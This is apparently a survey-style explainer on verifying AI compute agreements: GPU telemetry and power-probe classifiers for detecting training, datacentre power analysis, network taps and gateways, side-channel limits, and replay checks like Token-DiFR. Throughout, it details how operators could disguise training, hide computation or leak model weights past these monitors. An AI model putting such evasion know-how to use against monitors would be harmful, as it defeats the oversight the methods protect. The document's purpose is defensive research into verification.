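Rahman and Tajdari also argue that slower training would make disguises too expensive for the largest runs. They give no measurements of the slowdown, but *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* found that four disguises reduced training speed by 28% to 69%. To finish on time, an operator would need about 1.4 to 3.3 times as many chips. The cost might deter a company, but a government that considered the model vital to its security might be willing to pay it.

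The strongest evidence for the defender comes from machines with several GPUs, since any large training run needs many chips. But the biggest machine tested had only eight GPUs, while a frontier model may need thousands of chips across many connected machines. Rahman and Tajdari expect the communication between machines to make training just as recognisable, but they haven't tested this. They also designed all four multi-GPU disguises before they gave the attacker access to the classifier's internals.

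They attribute part of the multi-GPU result to traffic over NVLink, the fast connection between Nvidia GPUs in the same machine. None of the nine readings measures NVLink traffic, so the classifier could detect it only through its effects on readings such as power. Those effects might differ in a large cluster.

The attacker's tools were limited too. All the disguises used PyTorch, a standard framework for building and training models, and none involved rewriting the low-level programs that run on the GPU. The tests covered only Nvidia chips, so a verifier would need new data before applying the method to chips from Google, Amazon or Huawei.

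The defender seems to have an advantage against kinds of disguise it already has examples of, at least on small machines. The contest doesn't show that this advantage would hold against a government with its own experts and a cluster of 10,000 chips.

### Who controls the readings

A cloud company checking its customers can fairly easily ensure that the readings are genuine, because it controls the machines and customers control only the programs they run on them. It could therefore use such a classifier without waiting for new hardware. A customer that split a large training run among several cloud companies to stay below a reporting threshold would have to evade the classifier at each one.

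It is much harder to ensure that the readings are accurate when the verifier is checking the owner of the machines, because the owner controls the software that collects them. Kimpson and colleagues write that the tamper-resistant hardware and trusted monitoring software needed to prevent false readings don't yet exist.

Even an honest operator may object to sharing its readings, because they might reveal details of its model. Rahman and Tajdari describe the readings as privacy-preserving because they don't include the model's parameters, its training data or the customer's code. But Kimpson and colleagues cite studies in which other programs on the same machine used power and energy counters to work out a model's architecture. Nine readings a second probably reveal less than the counters in those studies did, though a rival state would want to test that before agreeing to share them.

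### More detailed counters

GPUs also contain performance counters that record what each small program on the chip does, such as how much data it loads. *Wave* (Xu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) uses these counters to check a model's size during inference.

The study's code, in sept-usc's *Wave* repository, checks an operator's claim that its model is no larger than a certain size. It searches for a larger model that could have produced the same counter readings. If it finds one, the readings don't support the claim. The researchers tested the method on an H100 and two consumer GPUs, using claimed sizes 25% above and below the true size.

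A verifier could use such a check to enforce a limit on the size of the models a cluster runs. Customers could use it to check that a cloud company is running the large model they paid for. The check doesn't show whether the GPU is training.

Rahman and Tajdari report that Wave identifies inference workloads with 87–93% accuracy from 24 counters. Their own method achieves higher accuracy from simpler readings, but the two results aren't directly comparable because Wave distinguishes between kinds of inference.

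The main drawback of Wave is how much it slows the job. Rahman and Tajdari report that it adds 1,200% to 5,300% to the running time, so a one-hour job would take between 13 and 54 hours. No operator would accept that for continuous monitoring. A verifier could instead check short samples, but the operator would notice the slowdown during each check and could return to other work afterwards.

Much of this overhead may come from Nsight Compute, the Nvidia tool that Wave uses to read the counters. Nvidia designed it to help programmers examine their code, and it is very inefficient for continuous monitoring. *ShadowScope* (2025) proposes building simple checks into the GPU and reports an average slowdown of only 4.6%. Those checks detect interference with a GPU's programs, so they wouldn't replace Wave, but they suggest that detailed monitoring could have much lower overhead on future chips,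 though not on those already in use.

### Testing a GPU without trusting it

A verifier that can't trust the GPU's readings can give the GPU a puzzle and time the answer. A GPU that is busy with other work takes longer to answer. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* tests this approach, which is meant to work even if the operator has modified both the GPU and its host computer.

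The researchers designed three kinds of puzzle to test different parts of the chip. The first requires many guesses, which the GPU can make in parallel. The second requires calculations that it must do one after another. The third requires it to multiply large matrices, which is also most of the computation in running or training a language model. They gave these puzzles to GPUs that were already running language models. Larger models generally caused longer delays, so the response time provides some information about how busy the GPU is.

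They also designed a test of the GPU's memory:

1. The verifier fills a large part of the memory with random data, 60 gigabytes in the main experiment.
2. After a random wait of up to two minutes, it sends the GPU a calculation that requires this data.
3. It checks the answer and how long it took.

If the operator has moved the data out of the GPU's memory to make room for a model, the GPU has to fetch it over a slower connection. On an H100, this added more than 350 milliseconds, and the researchers could easily tell whether the data had been moved in 550 measurements. A 72-billion-parameter language model didn't fit in memory alongside the data, so running it caused a visible delay.

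The memory test uses little power and hardly slows other work, but it would leave the operator only 20 of the 80 gigabytes of memory on a standard H100. It therefore suits chips that an agreement requires to stay idle better than chips doing permitted work. Because the three puzzles run continuously, they increased the GPU's power use and noticeably slowed the language models.

Rahman and Tajdari's method measures whether a GPU is busy and how much of its memory is free. They describe it as a way to detect training, but a slow answer could mean that the GPU was training a forbidden model or serving customers. The language models in the experiments did only inference. The researchers also left the choice of thresholds to future work and didn't measure detection or false-alarm rates.

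The verifier also can't be sure which GPU solved the puzzle. The researchers propose fingerprinting the GPU by small rounding differences in its arithmetic, but these identify only the model of GPU. An answer from an undeclared H100 would look the same as one from the declared H100 that the verifier meant to test. The researchers consider this acceptable for their purposes, but it would be a serious weakness if the verifier didn't know how many H100s the operator had.

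## Detecting training from power measured outside the chip

An operator can falsify the readings a GPU reports, so a verifier may prefer to attach its own sensor to the cables that power the GPU. The current in those cables is harder to falsify because it depends on what the GPU is doing, and the operator would have to change the GPU's work to alter it.

Baker and colleagues include such sensors among their six layers of verification, partly because a verifier could add them to chips already in use. But in 2025 they listed several things that were still missing, including suitable sensors, tamper-proof server enclosures and a way to predict how much power a declared job should use. A researcher on the telemetry study plans tests with external sensors, according to a project page on the funding site Manifund.

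### A probe on one H200

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Simone Gargiulo and Gabriel Kulp measured the current supplied to one Nvidia H200 with a Rogowski probe, a coil that goes around a cable and detects changes in the cable's current by their effect on the magnetic field. They recorded for five seconds at a time, taking about 10 million readings per second.

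The researchers recorded 17 open-weight language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters, each ten times during inference and ten times during each of three kinds of training. They also recorded each of 25 non-AI workloads ten times, including sorting, random-number generation and an idle GPU. That gave 930 recordings: 510 of training, 170 of inference and 250 of non-AI work.

The signal's strength stays fairly steady during the forward and backward passes. During the weight update, the signal briefly weakens and shifts towards lower frequencies. This step distinguishes training from inference, which has no weight update.

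The classifier converts each recording into 30 features, 22 describing its frequencies and 8 describing its pattern over time. None depends on the overall strength of the signal. One random forest decides whether the work is AI, and a second decides whether AI work is training or inference. To test the classifier on unfamiliar models, the researchers repeatedly developed it on some models and tested it on the rest. Its accuracy was 97% and its macro F1 score was 0.955.

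An F1 score combines precision and recall. For training, precision is the share of recordings labelled "training" that really were training, and recall is the share of training recordings that got that label:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The macro F1 score is the average of the F1 scores for training, inference and non-AI work, so each class counts equally. A program that labelled every recording "training" would be 55% accurate here, but its macro F1 score would be 0.24.

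The classifier was still 94.6% accurate when Gargiulo and Kulp reduced the measurement rate to about 38,000 readings per second. At two bytes per reading, a large site with 10,000 probes would produce about 200 gigabytes of data per second at the original rate, but less than 1 gigabyte at the lower one.

### Results against disguised training

Gargiulo and Kulp then made 680 recordings of disguised training, using four disguises on all 17 models. For each disguise, they tested one version of the classifier trained without any disguised recordings and another trained on the other three disguises. The ranges below are 95% confidence intervals based on the variation between models.

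| Training recordings | Detected by a classifier that had seen no disguises | Detected by a classifier that had seen the other disguises |
|---|---|---|
| Undisguised | 94–100% | 100% |
| Disguise A | 100% | 100% |
| Disguise B | 74–92% | 100% |
| Disguise C | 80–100% | 99–100% |
| Disguise D | 30–74% | 48–88% |
| Disguise D, with an added rule | 90–100% | 98–100% |

The training data for both versions included all 17 models. In a separate test on unfamiliar models, a classifier trained on all four disguises detected 86–100% of disguise D without the added rule. An unfamiliar disguise therefore seems to hurt detection more than an unfamiliar model does, but no test combined the two.

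Disguise D was hard to detect because the weight update took up only about 1% of the recording, so it had little effect on features calculated over all five seconds. The added rule looks for the update itself. It finds the 20 milliseconds with the weakest signal and calculates how far the signal dropped:

dip depth = 1 − (average strength in those 20 milliseconds / median strength of the recording)

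A level signal has a dip depth near 0, while disguise D typically reached about 0.68. The rule changes a recording's label from inference to training if the dip is deep enough and mostly low-frequency. The frequency condition is meant to exclude ordinary pauses, which contain more high-frequency noise.

The researchers set the threshold for dip depth as low as they could without relabelling any genuine inference or non-AI recording. This guaranteed that the rule would add no false alarms on those recordings, so the result was not evidence of how the rule would perform on new ones. When they set the threshold using only some of the recordings and tested it on the others, the rule did add false alarms.

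They also designed the rule for disguise D and applied it only to that disguise. The rate of at least 98% is therefore weaker evidence about future disguises than the results for A, B and C, where the classifier used no tailored rule.

### What disguise costs in training speed

All four disguises slowed training. Gargiulo and Kulp measured the loss on four of the models, compared with ordinary training of the whole model:

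| Disguise | Training speed lost | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| A | 28–56% | 43% |
| B | 39–42% | 40% |
| C | 48–56% | 54% |
| D | 34–69% | 57% |

The hardest disguise to detect had the highest average overhead, though only 34% on the largest of the four models. It also restricts which parameters the operator can change.

Other disguises could be hard to detect while restricting training less. Gargiulo and Kulp tried only a few, and they suggest looking for such disguises.

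### How well the classifier transfers

All the evidence so far comes from one GPU, and the study's inference recordings covered only prompt processing. A real service also generates text, which uses the chip differently.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used Gargiulo and Kulp's published recordings to rebuild the classifier, then tested it on new recordings, also from an H200. The rebuilt classifier was not an exact copy, since its accuracy on the original recordings was 91%, lower than the original classifier's.

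The version of the detector developed without disguised examples flagged only 2.4% of the new prompt-reading recordings as training, but it completely missed one of three training runs that used an unfamiliar disguise. The version developed with disguised examples caught all three runs but also flagged all of the prompt-reading recordings. Neither version flagged any text generation as training.

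Every chatbot has to read prompts, so a classifier that always flags prompt reading would be useless for monitoring one. Kimpson's model had only 168 million parameters, which may have contributed to the error. A verifier would have to test the classifier on the operator's actual permitted work before relying on it.

### Comparing the current with declared work

Kimpson also tested a method that doesn't need examples of training. The verifier records the current while the operator does its declared work, and a program called an isolation forest later flags any five-second window that looks different. The program repeatedly splits the recorded data at random and gives a high score to windows that are easy to separate from the rest. The verifier sets the threshold for flagging using further recordings of declared work.

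Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of power data from one H200. The program flagged at least 99.9% of the windows containing training, including training disguised in any of five ways. For continuous monitoring, it raised an alarm when it flagged at least three of five consecutive windows. In the monitoring test, it detected all 188 episodes of hidden training, although an alarm was already on when 47 of them began. The median delay for new alarms was 3 seconds.

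The detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the GPU was idle for most of that time. It raised none during about half an hour of text generation, which is still compatible with a rate of up to about six an hour per GPU. At that rate, a site with 10,000 GPUs would have 60,000 false alarms an hour. The verifier would need much longer recordings to estimate how many inspectors to employ.

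The method also depends on complete and honest recordings of the declared work:

- When Kimpson left out idle time, the alarm was on for 99.97% of the time that the GPU was idle. A verifier would quickly notice this mistake.
- When training made up about 5% of the recordings used to set the threshold, the program stopped detecting one of the disguised runs altogether. It raised no extra alarms on permitted work, so nothing would have warned the verifier.

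To avoid the second problem, the verifier has to make sure no training happens during the recordings. Kimpson also recommends regularly testing the program on known training that resembles what an operator might hide. Testing it on ordinary training isn't enough, because the weakened program still flagged more than 99% of it.

Recordings from a single session aren't enough either. In one exploratory check, a program based on four minutes of text generation flagged 29% of the text generation recorded on other days. An operator running many models would need to provide recordings of all of them. Even then, an alarm would show only that the GPU had done undeclared work, which might be harmless computation the operator forgot to report.

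In both studies, each probe monitored one GPU. Kimpson didn't test whether one probe could monitor several, so a site with 10,000 GPUs might need 10,000 probes. Gargiulo and Kulp expect the verifier would need physical access and probably a continuous presence on site, which a rival government might refuse.

### Measuring a rack or a whole building

Measuring power at a rack or at the building's supply would require far fewer sensors. The meter would have to take several readings per second, unlike the utility records that can help locate undeclared sites.

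In a large training run, thousands of chips compute at the same time and then exchange results. Their power use rises while they compute and falls while they exchange results, in a cycle that takes about a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a program to find this cycle in a building's total power use.

The cycle's speed can drift, for example because one chip overheats and the others have to wait for it. The program therefore follows the cycle as its frequency changes:

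1. It divides five minutes of readings into overlapping 16-second sections.
2. For each section, it calculates how strongly the power varies at each frequency.
3. It finds the path through the sections that follows the strongest frequencies, with a penalty for every jump from one frequency to another.
4. It flags the five minutes if the path's average score, after penalties, is above a threshold.

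With a false-alarm rate of 1%, the program detected at least 96% of undisguised training. This required a meter that took at least two readings per second and averaged each over no more than half a second. With one reading per second, the detection rate fell to 33%.

However, Kimpson and colleagues tested the program only on simulated power. They based the training part of the simulation on published measurements, but designed the inference part themselves and didn't compare it with real data. They plan a test with real measurements from several GPUs but don't yet have the equipment.

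In the simulation, the most effective disguise hid 73% of five-minute periods. But by combining the evidence from a whole day, the program caught 87% of 200 disguised runs, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% per day. Monitoring for longer wouldn't have caught 25 of the 26 runs it missed, because they produced too little evidence.

This disguise made each token less useful for training, though it didn't reduce the number of tokens processed per second. In an experiment with a small model of 30 million parameters, the operator needed 93% more computation to get the same result, or 81% more after adjusting the training settings. A verifier that looked only at training speed would wrongly conclude that the disguise required no extra computation. How much extra computation a frontier model would need is unknown.

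The program detects a regular cycle in power use, but a chip's power-management system could produce a similar one, and so could processing a large batch of documents. Like the telemetry classifier, it would also raise alarms for training that the rules allow.

Energy storage could remove the signal altogether. Data centers may install batteries or similar equipment to protect the grid from rapid changes in demand, which would also smooth the power the meter measures. Kimpson and colleagues suggest placing a meter between the storage and the chips. If the storage is inside the racks, this would require much closer access than metering the whole building.

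### Estimating how much computation took place

A verifier might also use the total energy to check whether the operator did more computation than it declared. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson and colleagues calculated how much extra work a power meter could miss because the energy per calculation varies.

Let D be the number of declared calculations, and let each use between a and b joules. Let U be the uncertainty in the energy used for everything else, such as keeping an idle chip running, and let c be the least energy that a hidden calculation could use. The energy readings then allow for at most this many hidden calculations:

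hidden calculations ≤ ((b − a) × D + U) / c

The hidden work also has to fit into the time the declared work leaves free. On Nvidia A100s, a declared calculation in one common number format used between 1.10 and 2.19 trillionths of a joule. The verifier would therefore have to accept energy use of almost twice the minimum as consistent with an honest declaration.

In the worst case, the hidden work could equal 1.16 times everything the GPU could do in the declared format. The figure can exceed 1 because hidden work could use a faster format. This upper limit may not be achievable, but in a test the researchers hid work equal to 41% of the GPU's capacity, or about ten hours a day at full speed. They measured energy with the GPU's own counter, and an external meter would probably add uncertainty.

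Re-running the declared work on trusted chips would show how much energy it should have used. Kimpson and colleagues estimate that this could reduce the worst case from 1.16 to 0.34 of the GPU's capacity. With further assumptions about the hidden work and the idle chip, it would fall to 0.059. But these reductions require the verifier to know the GPU's clock speed during the original work, and no method for checking that independently is ready for use.

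## Recording network traffic and re-running declared work

Re-running declared work can check an operator's claims more directly than by predicting how much power the work should have drawn. If an operator says that a cluster answered a customer's question with a particular model, the verifier can give that model the same question and compare the answers. This requires a record of the cluster's inputs and outputs, made at the time, that the operator can't alter later, which network taps can provide.

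### From recording to comparison

Naci Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) describes such a check between rival states in a working paper, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*. It works in five steps:

1. A network tap on each cable in or out of the cluster copies the traffic.
2. The tap calculates a hash of each piece of traffic and sends only the hashes to the verifier. The operator stores the traffic itself.
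3. Later, perhaps months later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random. The operator has to supply the matching traffic to a closed facility on its own site.
4. Computers in the facility repeat the work that the operator says produced this traffic.
5. They check that the traffic matches its hash and that the repeated work gives the recorded output. Only the verdict leaves the facility.

A hash is a short number that a program calculates from a piece of data. SHA-256, a common method, produces 256 binary digits whether the data is one word or a whole library. Changing a single letter changes the hash completely, and nobody knows a practical way to find other data with the same hash. Once the verifier has the hash, the operator can't pass off a different record as the original, even though the verifier has never seen the original.

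Each state brings its own computers to do the comparison, because neither would trust the other's. Both sets of computers receive the same data, and the facility releases a verdict only if their results match.

An operator that can't supply traffic matching a hash has failed the check outright. A replay that gives the wrong output is harder to interpret, because the operator may have lied about the work or a machine may have malfunctioned. Cankaya points out that a cosmic ray can flip a bit and cause the same mismatch as a violation. An agreement would soon collapse if the verifier treated every mismatch as cheating, but an operator who could blame them all on faulty equipment could cheat with little risk. The two sides would need to measure how often honest work fails the check and agree beforehand on how to investigate mismatches. The working paper leaves that procedure to others.

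### Taps at the data center's boundary

Most of a data center's traffic stays inside it. The external cables carry customers' questions, the model's answers, and the instructions and files the operator sends in. Text takes up little space, so this traffic is small for such an expensive facility.

Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (April 2026), estimates that tapping the boundary would add less than 0.01% to the upfront cost of a large data center. The calculation starts with a unit of 256 Nvidia GPUs of the H100's generation. Scaling up figures that the Chinese company DeepSeek published for its own servers, Cankaya assumes that the unit generates 385,000 tokens per second. A service that sends each token to the customer immediately wraps it in formatting, which brings it to about 250 bytes:

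385,000 tokens × 250 bytes ≈ 96 megabytes per second ≈ 0.77 gigabits per second

A site with 200,000 GPUs has almost 800 such units, so it would send out about 600 gigabits per second. Cankaya then allows for 100 times as much traffic, or 60 terabits per second. Handling that would take about 150 programmable chips at $5,000 each and 300 optical transceivers at $450 each, for a total of $885,000. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Colossus 1 data center cost about $9.3 billion, so the taps would add 0.0095% to that cost.

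This figure covers materials only. The verifier would also have to pay for engineers, installation, guards, storage and the computers that do the replay. Even if these cost 100 times as much as the taps, the total would be about 1% of the site's cost. The traffic estimate is more likely to be wrong at a site that trains a model jointly with another site, because the two would exchange far more data than a chatbot sends to its customers.

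The check can still work on encrypted traffic, because the operator usually holds the keys and can supply them to the closed facility once they are no longer in use. The exception is hardware that hides the keys even from its owner, as Nvidia's confidential-computing features are designed to do.

In principle, boundary taps could be enough without any others, because an operator that trains a secret model has to send instructions into the cluster and get results out across that boundary. But this works only if every route out has a tap and the operator can't hide the results inside traffic that looks legitimate.

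### Taps between servers

Taps inside the data center would give the verifier a second record, closer to the computation. During training, the chips constantly exchange gradients, the numbers used to update the model's parameters. A sample of that traffic could show whether the chips were training the declared model.

The volume of traffic makes recording difficult. In Cankaya's example, the links connecting a 256-GPU unit to others can carry 204.8 terabits per second, about 270,000 times the unit's estimated boundary traffic. Recording one unit's links at full speed for a day would take about 2.2 million terabytes of storage.

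Cankaya therefore proposes recording a random sample of the traffic. A splitter on each optical fibre would divert a small part of the light, and an optical switch would connect one fibre at a time to the recording equipment, without the operator knowing which one. Recording 0.01% of the traffic would cost about $25,000 per unit, or 0.2% of the unit's estimated price of $12 million. Tapping links deeper inside the unit could cost up to 1.5% of that price.

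Splitters also make the links less reliable, because they divert light from links that often have little to spare. Cankaya cites measurements from Meta's data centers which suggest that diverting even 10% of the light would noticeably increase failures. Since a brief interruption on one link can hold up a training job on thousands of chips, an operator would have good reason to object.

Many of the most important links are electrical, not optical. Nvidia connects the 72 GPUs in its current large racks with copper, and a tap can't simply split an electrical signal as it can split light. The makers of the switches or signal boosters would have to add a monitoring output, which Cankaya expects to take at least a year before manufacturing could begin. Google connects its chips in groups called pods, which can contain more than 9,000 chips each. A company could complete a frontier training run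 inside one pod without sending anything past a tap between pods.

Cankaya would therefore tap the connections to the storage system before those between chips. The storage connections carry the models and datasets that the chips load, and the snapshots of a model that the chips save during training. The research note's summary gives the cost of the taps as 0.3–0.5% of the data center's cost, but its detailed calculation gives 0.6–0.75%. The taps could hash all of this traffic, but there is so much of it that the operator might have to delete the data once the verifier had checked it.

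Hashes are less suitable for the traffic between chips. The operator can't store all of that traffic, and if it later regenerates a piece, a rounding difference in the last digit will change the whole hash. For these samples, the tap might have to store the data instead of a hash.

### A gateway that neither side has to trust

A tap processes the operator's confidential data on behalf of the verifier, so each side has a reason to tamper with it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, describes a boundary tap called a Secure Gateway Device, which is meant to work even though neither side trusts the other's chips.

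Data travels through a network in packets. Each packet has a payload, such as part of an answer, and a header that helps deliver it. Some numbers in the header are arbitrary, so an operator could use them, or the packets' timing, to carry a message. The gateway overwrites these numbers with random ones and sends the packets out on a fixed schedule.

Either side could use the random numbers to send a message if it chose them alone, so the two sides choose them jointly. Each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, then both reveal their numbers and the gateway combines them, so neither side can control the result.

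A second processor, supplied by the verifier, hashes the payloads and sends the hash to the verifier through an optical fibre. A glass splitter on that fibre gives the operator an exact copy of everything sent. The operator still has the original traffic, so it can calculate the hashes itself and confirm that the verifier is receiving nothing else.

This design doesn't require a chip that both sides trust. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of ways to verify chip manufacturing, which found that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. A glass splitter is much easier to inspect than a chip because it contains no logic. Each side still has to trust its own chips, and the verifier has to be sure that no cable bypasses the gateway.

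Hashes protect the operator's data only if the verifier can't guess it. If each payload contained a single token from a vocabulary of 200,000, and nothing else that varied, the verifier could calculate all 200,000 hashes in advance and look up the answer. For longer payloads, the number of possibilities grows quickly:

possible payloads = (vocabulary size)^(number of tokens)

A specialised chip like those used for Bitcoin mining might calculate 5.2 × 10²⁰ hashes in a month, enough to try every sequence of three tokens but not every sequence of four. Real text is more predictable than random tokens. If only about 1,000 tokens are plausible at each point, the chip could try every sequence of six and about half of all sequences of seven. Cankaya and colleagues suggest putting at least ten tokens in each payload, or hashing many packets together.

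An operator with 100,000 GPUs producing 200 million tokens per second would need about 1.26 million terabytes to store a year of outgoing traffic. The hard drives would cost around €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of the data center, according to the paper. This estimate is pessimistic because it assumes the operator stores the formatting around every token and uses no compression.

Nobody had built the gateway when the paper appeared. The researchers ran a Python simulation that handled about 39 megabits per second, roughly 1/8,000 of the traffic they expect from a site with 100,000 GPUs. They argue that the gateway can reach the required speed because other teams have built similar packet-rewriting devices that handle 100 gigabits per second, and stock exchanges already use fast taps to record trades. They expect a demonstration to take a small team of engineers a few months. The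 gateway's detection rate will be unknown until someone builds it and tries to get data past it.

### Closing the channels that taps don't cover

The case for boundary taps is that hidden work is of little use if the operator can't get the results out. A single unmonitored route would undermine that case, and electronic equipment can send signals by radio, by sound or through its power supply as well as over cables.

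MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) surveys these routes and proposes limiting the leakage to a few kilobits per second, concluding that blocking them completely is unnecessary. At 5 kilobits per second, leaking a model with 70 billion parameters, stored at one byte per parameter, would take more than three years.

The limit rests on a standard result in information theory, the Shannon–Hartley theorem. For a channel with a frequency range B, a signal of power S and background noise of power N, the most information that anyone can send per second is:

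C = B × log₂(1 + S/N)

The verifier can reduce the signal S with metal enclosures and electrical filters, and increase the noise N by adding more. Sensors also force the operator to keep any signal weak, and inspectors can look for hidden transmitters. To limit a radio channel with a bandwidth of one gigahertz to one kilobit per second, these measures together would have to keep the signal about 1.4 million times weaker than the noise.

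MIRI estimates that materials would cost $35,000 to $150,000 for a group of eight server racks, or about 0.1–0.5% of the racks' price. Guards and inspections would cost extra. Taking ten racks apart to look for hidden parts could destroy equipment worth tens of millions of dollars.

The limit would apply to each enclosed group of racks, so leakage could add up across a large site. With 72 GPUs in each rack, a site with 200,000 GPUs would have about 350 groups of eight racks. If each group leaked 5 kilobits per second, the site could leak about 1.7 megabits per second in total, enough to send out a terabyte in less than two months. A verifier would therefore have to set a limit for the whole site and use it to calculate a stricter limit for each group.

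All of this is a reasoned estimate. The study is based on a three-week literature survey and recommends that the parties to an agreement build a prototype and have experts attack it before relying on it.

### Replaying a training run

A verifier can learn less from boundary traffic about training than about inference. A chatbot sends out answers all day, and the verifier can replay each one. A training run might take in a dataset at the start and send out nothing until the model is finished, months later.

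Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a way to collect evidence during the run. The title refers to Chinchilla, a language model that DeepMind announced in 2022. The scheme depends on snapshots of the model's weights, the parameters that training adjusts:

1. Software built into each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the weights in the chip's memory, in a form that inspectors can retrieve later.
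2. The operator keeps a record of each training run, including the data, the code and further snapshots made along the way.
3. Inspectors pick chips at random and retrieve their snapshots.
4. For each snapshot, the operator has to identify the training run that it came from and prove that the recorded data and code led to those weights.

The verifier checks the proof by re-running parts of the training on a cluster that both sides trust. It loads one of the operator's snapshots, trains for a short segment on the recorded data, and compares the resulting weights with the next snapshot. A snapshot that doesn't match any declared run would be evidence of undeclared training.

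The number of chips inspectors need to sample depends on how many the forbidden run uses and how long it lasts. Suppose a country has a million chips and uses 5,000 of them for a three-month forbidden run. By the same arithmetic as for missing chips, inspectors need to sample about 460 chips for a 90% chance of picking at least one of the 5,000, or about 154 a month over the three months. If the run took only one month on the same number of chips, they would have to sample all 460 in that month. They would need about twice as many if only half of the chips in the run had saved a usable snapshot.

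The scheme also requires chip software that the operator can't alter, and a registry that tracks every large stock of chips. Shavit had no proven protocol for the replay step and presented finding one as an open problem, related to earlier research on "proof of learning". The paper identifies problems a verifier would have to solve, but it doesn't establish a detection rate.

### Why identical runs give different numbers

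Replay is complicated because AI chips often give different results for the same work. They round their results, and the effect of rounding depends on the order of the calculation.

If a computer that keeps only three significant digits adds 4 to 1,000, it gets 1,004 and rounds this to 1,000. Adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But if it adds the two 4s first and then adds 1,000, it gets 1,008 and rounds this to 1,010. Real chips keep more digits, but they add many more numbers, and the order can change with the type of chip, the software and the number of customers the chip is serving at that moment.

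A tiny rounding difference can change a language model's whole answer. When two candidates for the next token are nearly tied, rounding may decide between them, and every later token depends on that choice. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which researchers gave a large model the same input 1,000 times, with all deliberate randomness switched off, and got 80 different outputs.

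The verifier can keep these differences from building up by checking each token separately, based on the recorded tokens before it. For example, to check token 51, it gives its own copy of the model the question and the first 50 tokens of the recorded answer, then checks whether token 51 is one the model would have chosen. A chip can check all the tokens in an answer in parallel, so checking an answer is typically three to five times as fast as generating it.

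This shortcut doesn't work for training, because each step starts from the weights the previous step produced. Small differences can accumulate over a long segment. Shorter segments keep the differences smaller but require the operator to save more snapshots.

### Tests of replay on inference

The method that Karvonen and colleagues developed, Token-DiFR, also has to deal with deliberate randomness. A language model gives every possible next token a score, and the software usually adds random noise to the scores so that the model doesn't always give the same answer. It then picks the token with the highest total:

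total = model's score + temperature × noise

Temperature controls how varied the answers are. If the operator and the verifier use the same seed (the starting number for the random generator), they get the same noise, so any remaining difference must come from rounding or from the operator having done something other than the declared work.

For each token, the verifier subtracts the recorded token's total from the highest total in its own calculation. Suppose "cat" has the highest total, 9.31. If the recorded token is "cat", the difference is zero. If it is "dog", with a total of 9.30, the difference is 0.01, which rounding could explain. If the recorded token's total is 4.00, the difference is 5.31, which is almost certainly too large for rounding to explain.

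The verifier sets the tolerance by running the permitted model on trusted machines and recording how large the differences get. It then averages the differences over many tokens of the operator's work and raises an alarm if the average is outside the normal range.

More than 98% of tokens matched exactly in honest runs. Token-DiFR distinguished the full model from a version whose parameters were reduced to four bits each, with an AUC above 0.999 after 300 tokens (a few paragraphs of text). A provider might use the reduced version to save money while charging for the full model.

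AUC, the area under the curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen violation gets a higher score than a randomly chosen permitted case. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. With an AUC of 0.999, a verifier that accepts a 1% false-alarm rate will detect at least 90% of violations, and the detection rate may be much higher. The same AUC gives less assurance at a false-alarm rate of one in a million, which a verifier might need if it checked millions of answers a day.

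The tolerance has to be wider if the operator uses several types of chip. Karvonen and colleagues pooled honest results from different Nvidia GPUs and tested four changes: the four-bit model, lower precision in the model's working memory, a wrong seed, and a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0. The method reliably detected all four within a few thousand tokens on the smaller of two models, but on the larger one the temperature change was hard to distinguish from ordinary differences between A100 and H200 GPUs. When the operator and the verifier both used H200s, the results for the larger model were about as good as for the smaller one.

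The only extra data Token-DiFR needs from the operator is the seed. Other methods require the operator to save a fingerprint of the model's internal calculations, typically 5 to 20 bytes per token. One of these, TOPLOC, records the 128 largest values in the model's last internal layer. According to Karvonen and colleagues, TOPLOC uses a single tolerance for all models and fails to detect small changes such as reduced precision. Their fingerprint method, Activation-DiFR, detected the four-bit model from two tokens with an AUC above 0.999, and needed 25–75% less data than earlier methods.

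Fingerprints show that the model processed a text, but not that it wrote the text. Seeds don't have this weakness, so Token-DiFR is more useful to a verifier concerned about what leaves a data center, even though it needs more tokens.

An operator could instead supply a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that it did a calculation correctly and reveals nothing else about the calculation. This would avoid the problem of tolerance, but it is currently far too slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that takes about 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion parameters, so proving one 200-token answer would take about six days.

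Replay already has a commercial use. When several companies offer the same open-weight model, a customer can replay some of a company's answers to check whether it is running the model as advertised. These customers mostly need to detect bugs and cost-cutting, which are what these tests covered. A state that knew the tolerance and tried to stay within it would be harder to catch.

### What fits inside the tolerance

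Whenever the verifier accepts more than one possible token, the operator can encode a little information in which one it chooses. Cankaya and colleagues use a 2025 result by Rinberg and colleagues to estimate how much. A free choice from a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens could carry 17 bits. Replay with shared seeds, at a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, left less than 0.5% of that capacity, or about 0.1 bits per token.

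This is still a lot for a large site. If 200,000 GPUs each produced 2,000 tokens per second, the operator could send out:

200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits per second

A terabyte, enough for a very large model, would take less than three days to send. This is a worst case, because it assumes every GPU is working at full speed and the operator controls every answer. But the rate is thousands of times the few kilobits per second that MIRI would accept through other channels. Spending more on metal enclosures would achieve little until replay became more exact.

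Cankaya's research note on taps estimates that around 100 bits per second in total could leak past well-designed boundary taps, a factor of 400,000 below the previous figure. It describes this rate as the most important unknown about the taps. The lower estimate presumably depends on replay being almost perfect.

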